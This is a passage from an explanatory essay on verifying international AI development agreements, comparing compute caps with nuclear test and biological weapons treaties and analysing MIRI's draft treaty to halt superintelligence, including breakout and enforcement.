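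A cap also limits computing, which is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses caps because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a more direct rule, such as requiring approval of a developer's case that its model is safe. Two governments could therefore verify compliance with a cap perfectly and still allow a dangerous model that stays under it.

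### What arms control suggests

Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree, and that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. Underground testing continued for decades.

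A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it didn't come into force for 16 years, largely because Americans doubted that they could check Soviet compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. The American method measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, which indicated the size of the explosion. Engineers also had to convince the hosts that the instruments wouldn't record the weapon's design. Two years later the governments signed new inspection rules, and the treaty came into force that December.

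The experiment let officials argue about measurements instead of motives. An AI version could use civilian data centres. Each side would train a harmless model and seal a record of the number of operations used, while the other side's engineers estimated that number from power and network readings. Comparing the estimates with the sealed records would show how large the errors were. Bucknall and colleagues rated such research among the safer subjects for rivals to study together, and scholars may be able to do the preparatory work. In November, Chinese and Western authors jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on the possibilities and limits of such cooperation.

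The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme, partly behind a civilian drug and vaccine organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The programme's scale became clear in the West only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

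Inspections might not have exposed all of this, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much of the same equipment. The size of an explosion is much easier to measure. A cap on the amount of computing used in training resembles the limit on nuclear tests, because that computing leaves physical traces. A ban on certain research, or on military use of a model, is more like the biological weapons ban. Pasechnik's case also shows that insiders can reveal violations, but that a government may wait a long time for one to come forward. Fear and loyalty affected all the staff at once. If each had decided independently, even a tiny chance of any one person defecting should have exposed such a large programme sooner.

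### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until developers can do so safely. They mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, not AI in general, as the Trump administration does. Their main terms are:

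| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Unrestricted |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Banned |
| Use of existing models, and safe systems for specific tasks such as driving | Allowed |

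The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek used about four times as much computing for its R1 model, released in January 2025, so the treaty would forbid a company from retraining even that model from scratch. At the chip speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule on groups of chips is a sensible safeguard for the ban. But the same chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days. Small runs that require approval could therefore go unseen, and inspectors would need other evidence to find them.

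Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an executive council and admit other states over time. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they expect someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they want the whole world to join.

Enforcement would come in stages. Members would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement. If a country still pursued superintelligence, they would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The draft's main text doesn't specify those means, but it cites earlier interventions against arms-control violators. In nuclear history, such interventions have included sabotage and air strikes.

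The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and governments have strong controls on misuse. They concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks and give up America's lead. Chinese critics of equal limits fear that a freeze would preserve that lead. Both concerns have some basis, since American companies would keep their better models but lose the chance to pull further ahead.

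Scher and colleagues justify these burdens by the risk of human extinction, arguing that even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable. An official who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could accept everything they say about verification and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they offer a gradual route that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

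### Intrusion, breakout and punishment

The draft would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. It would also involve interviewing researchers and watching what they work on. Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI, and neither government will readily let foreigners into the buildings where that work happens. Protecting commercial secrets is another concern. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the biological weapons ban, arguing that it would expose government and company secrets without reliably catching cheats.

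Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military sites and letting programs, instead of people, examine secret data. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because each side must also trust the equipment that runs the programs. Critics of the MIRI draft also worry that governments would use the power to monitor computing and researchers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. Only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon will find that reply persuasive.

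*Breakout* means leaving an agreement openly and racing ahead before anyone can respond. It could happen quickly under the draft, which lets countries keep their chips. At the speed assumed above, a country that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. A single run of that size wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, and the country would have to make up for the years when research was banned. But the other members might have only weeks to react.

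Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, because Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this because people would also lose the use of safe AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and a firm response would be enough. A less drastic compromise might be to spread the chips over many sites in several countries, so that nobody could seize enough of them in a day.

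A firm response is hardest to imagine against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Members could sanction a small state or sabotage its data centre, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. International inspectors can't solve this problem. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what AI inspectors might borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. That agency looks for violations but leaves punishment to governments, mainly through the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from past security agreements, lists how to respond to confirmed violations among the questions that still need work.

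The usual penalty for cheating on an agreement between the superpowers has been the end of the agreement. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty with a new missile, argued about it for five years and then withdrew. The threat of losing a treaty can deter cheating if both sides value the treaty and discover violations early, but taking five years to act on a violation would be far too slow for AI.

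Washington and Beijing could shorten the argument over a suspected violation by agreeing in advance how to respond. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as nuclear inspectors do. The two governments could agree that if one side keeps inspectors out of a declared site for 48 hours, the other may suspend its own compliance with the cap until the inspectors get in. The side denied access would regain its freedom to train within two days, without having to prove what was happening inside or attack anyone. It could still lose the race if its rival had been preparing in secret for months.
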